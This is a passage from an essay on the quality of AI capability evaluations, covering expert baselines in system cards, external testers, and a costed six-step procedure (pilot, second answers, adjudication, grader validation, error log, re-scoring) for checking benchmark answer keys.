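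This conclusion is reasonable, because a person can do well on one well-defined modelling task and still be unable to lead a research project. But it gives more weight to experts' opinions about the model's weaknesses than to the measured comparison with experts. Readers can't repeat the modelling test or regrade the answers, because the data are unpublished. They must also rely on Anthropic's summary of the experts' sessions with the model, since publishing the sessions in full could be dangerous.

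The percentile is also less precise than it appears. If the 57 people are a random sample of experts of this kind, a result at their 75th percentile could be anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of all such experts. Some of the 57 may have taken the test years ago with weaker software, so experts with current tools might do better.

Another baseline in the card was much less useful. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the expert baseline of 22.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 48.3%. Once several generations of models have passed a baseline, passing it again adds little information about risk.

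Concerns about a test's validity can also lead a developer to discount a worrying score. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sensible, but the use of simulated people was known before the test began. If a developer states in advance which results would change its mind, as STREAM recommends, readers can tell whether it would have raised the same objection to a reassuring score.

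Outside evaluators can check some of what readers cannot. SecureBio tests models before release and publishes some of its reports independently of the developers. Its access can be short, though. It had about a week with test versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio found that the model exceeded all the expert scores on its question-and-answer tests, but results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive.

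### A quality-control procedure, step by step

Evaluators have used each of the following six steps, though few have used all six. To compare their costs, suppose a team is building a benchmark of 200 short-answer questions. Each question takes an expert half an hour, and experts earn $120 an hour, about the rate in TasteVal.

| Step | Assumed work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Three experts try 20 questions | 30 | $3,600 |
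| Independent second answers | One new expert answers each question | 100 | $12,000 |
| Adjudication | An hour on each of 40 disputed questions | 40 | $4,800 |
| Grader validation | Two experts mark 200 answers, at 10 minutes each | 67 | $8,000 |
| Error log | Occasional updates | 10 | $1,200 |
| Re-scoring | Regrading saved answers and checking changes | 10 | $1,200 |
| Total | | 257 | $30,800 |

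A pilot with experts should come first, because unclear instructions are easiest to fix before hundreds of questions have been written. Mei and colleagues tested their own list of questions in four rounds, then spent three weeks training their other annotators and clarifying ambiguous definitions. Only 22% of the papers in their survey described any procedure for ensuring the quality of human judgements, a category that includes pilots and training.

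Next, an expert who hasn't seen the answer key should answer each question. Asking someone to approve a stored answer takes less time, but it can introduce the bias towards proposed labels that Penquitt and colleagues found. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that up to five experts attempted each question in BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems. Anthropic removed four questions with flawed wording. At least one expert solved each of 76 remaining questions, but nobody solved the other 23, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of these may be impossible. Independent answers support a key when they match it, but they can't show whether an unsolved question is hard or broken. This step takes far more than half an hour per item on more complex tasks. Engineers spent about two hours per task repairing and re-solving SWE-Bench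 Pro's flagged tasks.

When the second answer differs from the key, somebody has to decide which is right. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read described how they resolved disagreements. Of these, 38% used a majority vote and 17% a discussion. Discussion is usually better for an answer key, because one expert may have noticed a decisive fact that the others missed. In Reed and colleagues' own study, two of them independently assessed most of the tests, all three discussed the differences, and they voted only on the few they couldn't resolve. If experts still can't agree on a single answer, the team should remove the question or accept several answers.

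The team should then validate the grader on answers from models like those it will test. The cost depends on how long the answers are. One hundred comparisons of professional work would cost about $8,600 at GDPval's rate of about $86 each. Teams can reduce this cost by sharing labels, as OpenAI did with its physicians' judgements for HealthBench.

After release, the team needs a dated log of each error, its correction and the scores affected. Anthropic's system cards have a simple version. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, the company listed several corrections, including removing a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected the model's name on figures in three sections. Mei and colleagues' paper on good reporting also has a discrepancy to log. It gives its annotators' agreement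 on yes-or-no questions as 81% in the methods section but 73% in a sample paragraph offered as a template.

The team should re-score every model after a correction. If only the answer key has changed, the team can regrade saved answers at almost no cost, as Liu did with 800 saved conversations from τ²-bench. It should regrade the human baseline too, since people may also have been marked down because of the wrong key. If the wording of a question has changed, both people and models have to attempt it again. This can be the most expensive correction, so it makes sense to settle the wording before collecting a baseline.

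### The case for doing less

The full procedure would be excessive for many studies. In the survey by Mei and colleagues, the median paper had people judge 170 samples, and the most common number of graders was three. If three graders each spent five minutes on every sample, the study would take about 43 hours of work, and the 257 hours in the example would be six times as long. The same $30,800 is much easier to justify for a benchmark that many developers will use for years. It is also about a seventh of the estimated cost of TasteVal's human attempts.

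A shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. Dyno has had 57 participants since 2018, or about seven a year. Anyone who helps check an answer key can't later take the test as a baseliner, so in a small field, improving quality control can leave fewer experts for the baseline.

Each additional reviewer could also leak the questions. Teams can limit this risk by giving each reviewer only part of the test and, as Bean and colleagues recommend, by keeping some questions private. However, outsiders can't find errors in the private questions.

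Delay is a stronger objection to checks that happen just before a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that companies often test models under intense time pressure, and a three-week training programme would not have fitted into the one week SecureBio had with GPT-5.5. But a team can complete the pilot, second answers and adjudication before the model exists. Only the part of grader validation that uses the new model's answers has to wait for the model.

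Most proposals for proportionate effort let evaluators skip a step if they explain why. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each omission, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain any field they leave blank. Under STREAM, a developer can earn full credit for explaining why it did not validate a model judge. If a test is not central to the safety assessment, the developer can say so instead of specifying which scores would be worrying.

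Explanations take little time to write, but their reliability depends on the people who write them. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in conference checklists themselves, and reviewers rarely verify the answers. Writing an explanation also doesn't reveal errors in the answer key.

A better way to save money on the answer key is to check a random sample first. In the example, independent answers to 60 of the 200 questions would take 30 hours instead of 100. If all 60 answers in the key were right, the key's error rate would probably be below 5%, which is good enough for a rough comparison of models whose scores are far apart. If the sample contained several errors, or if a release decision depended on a difference of a few points, the team should check the other 140.
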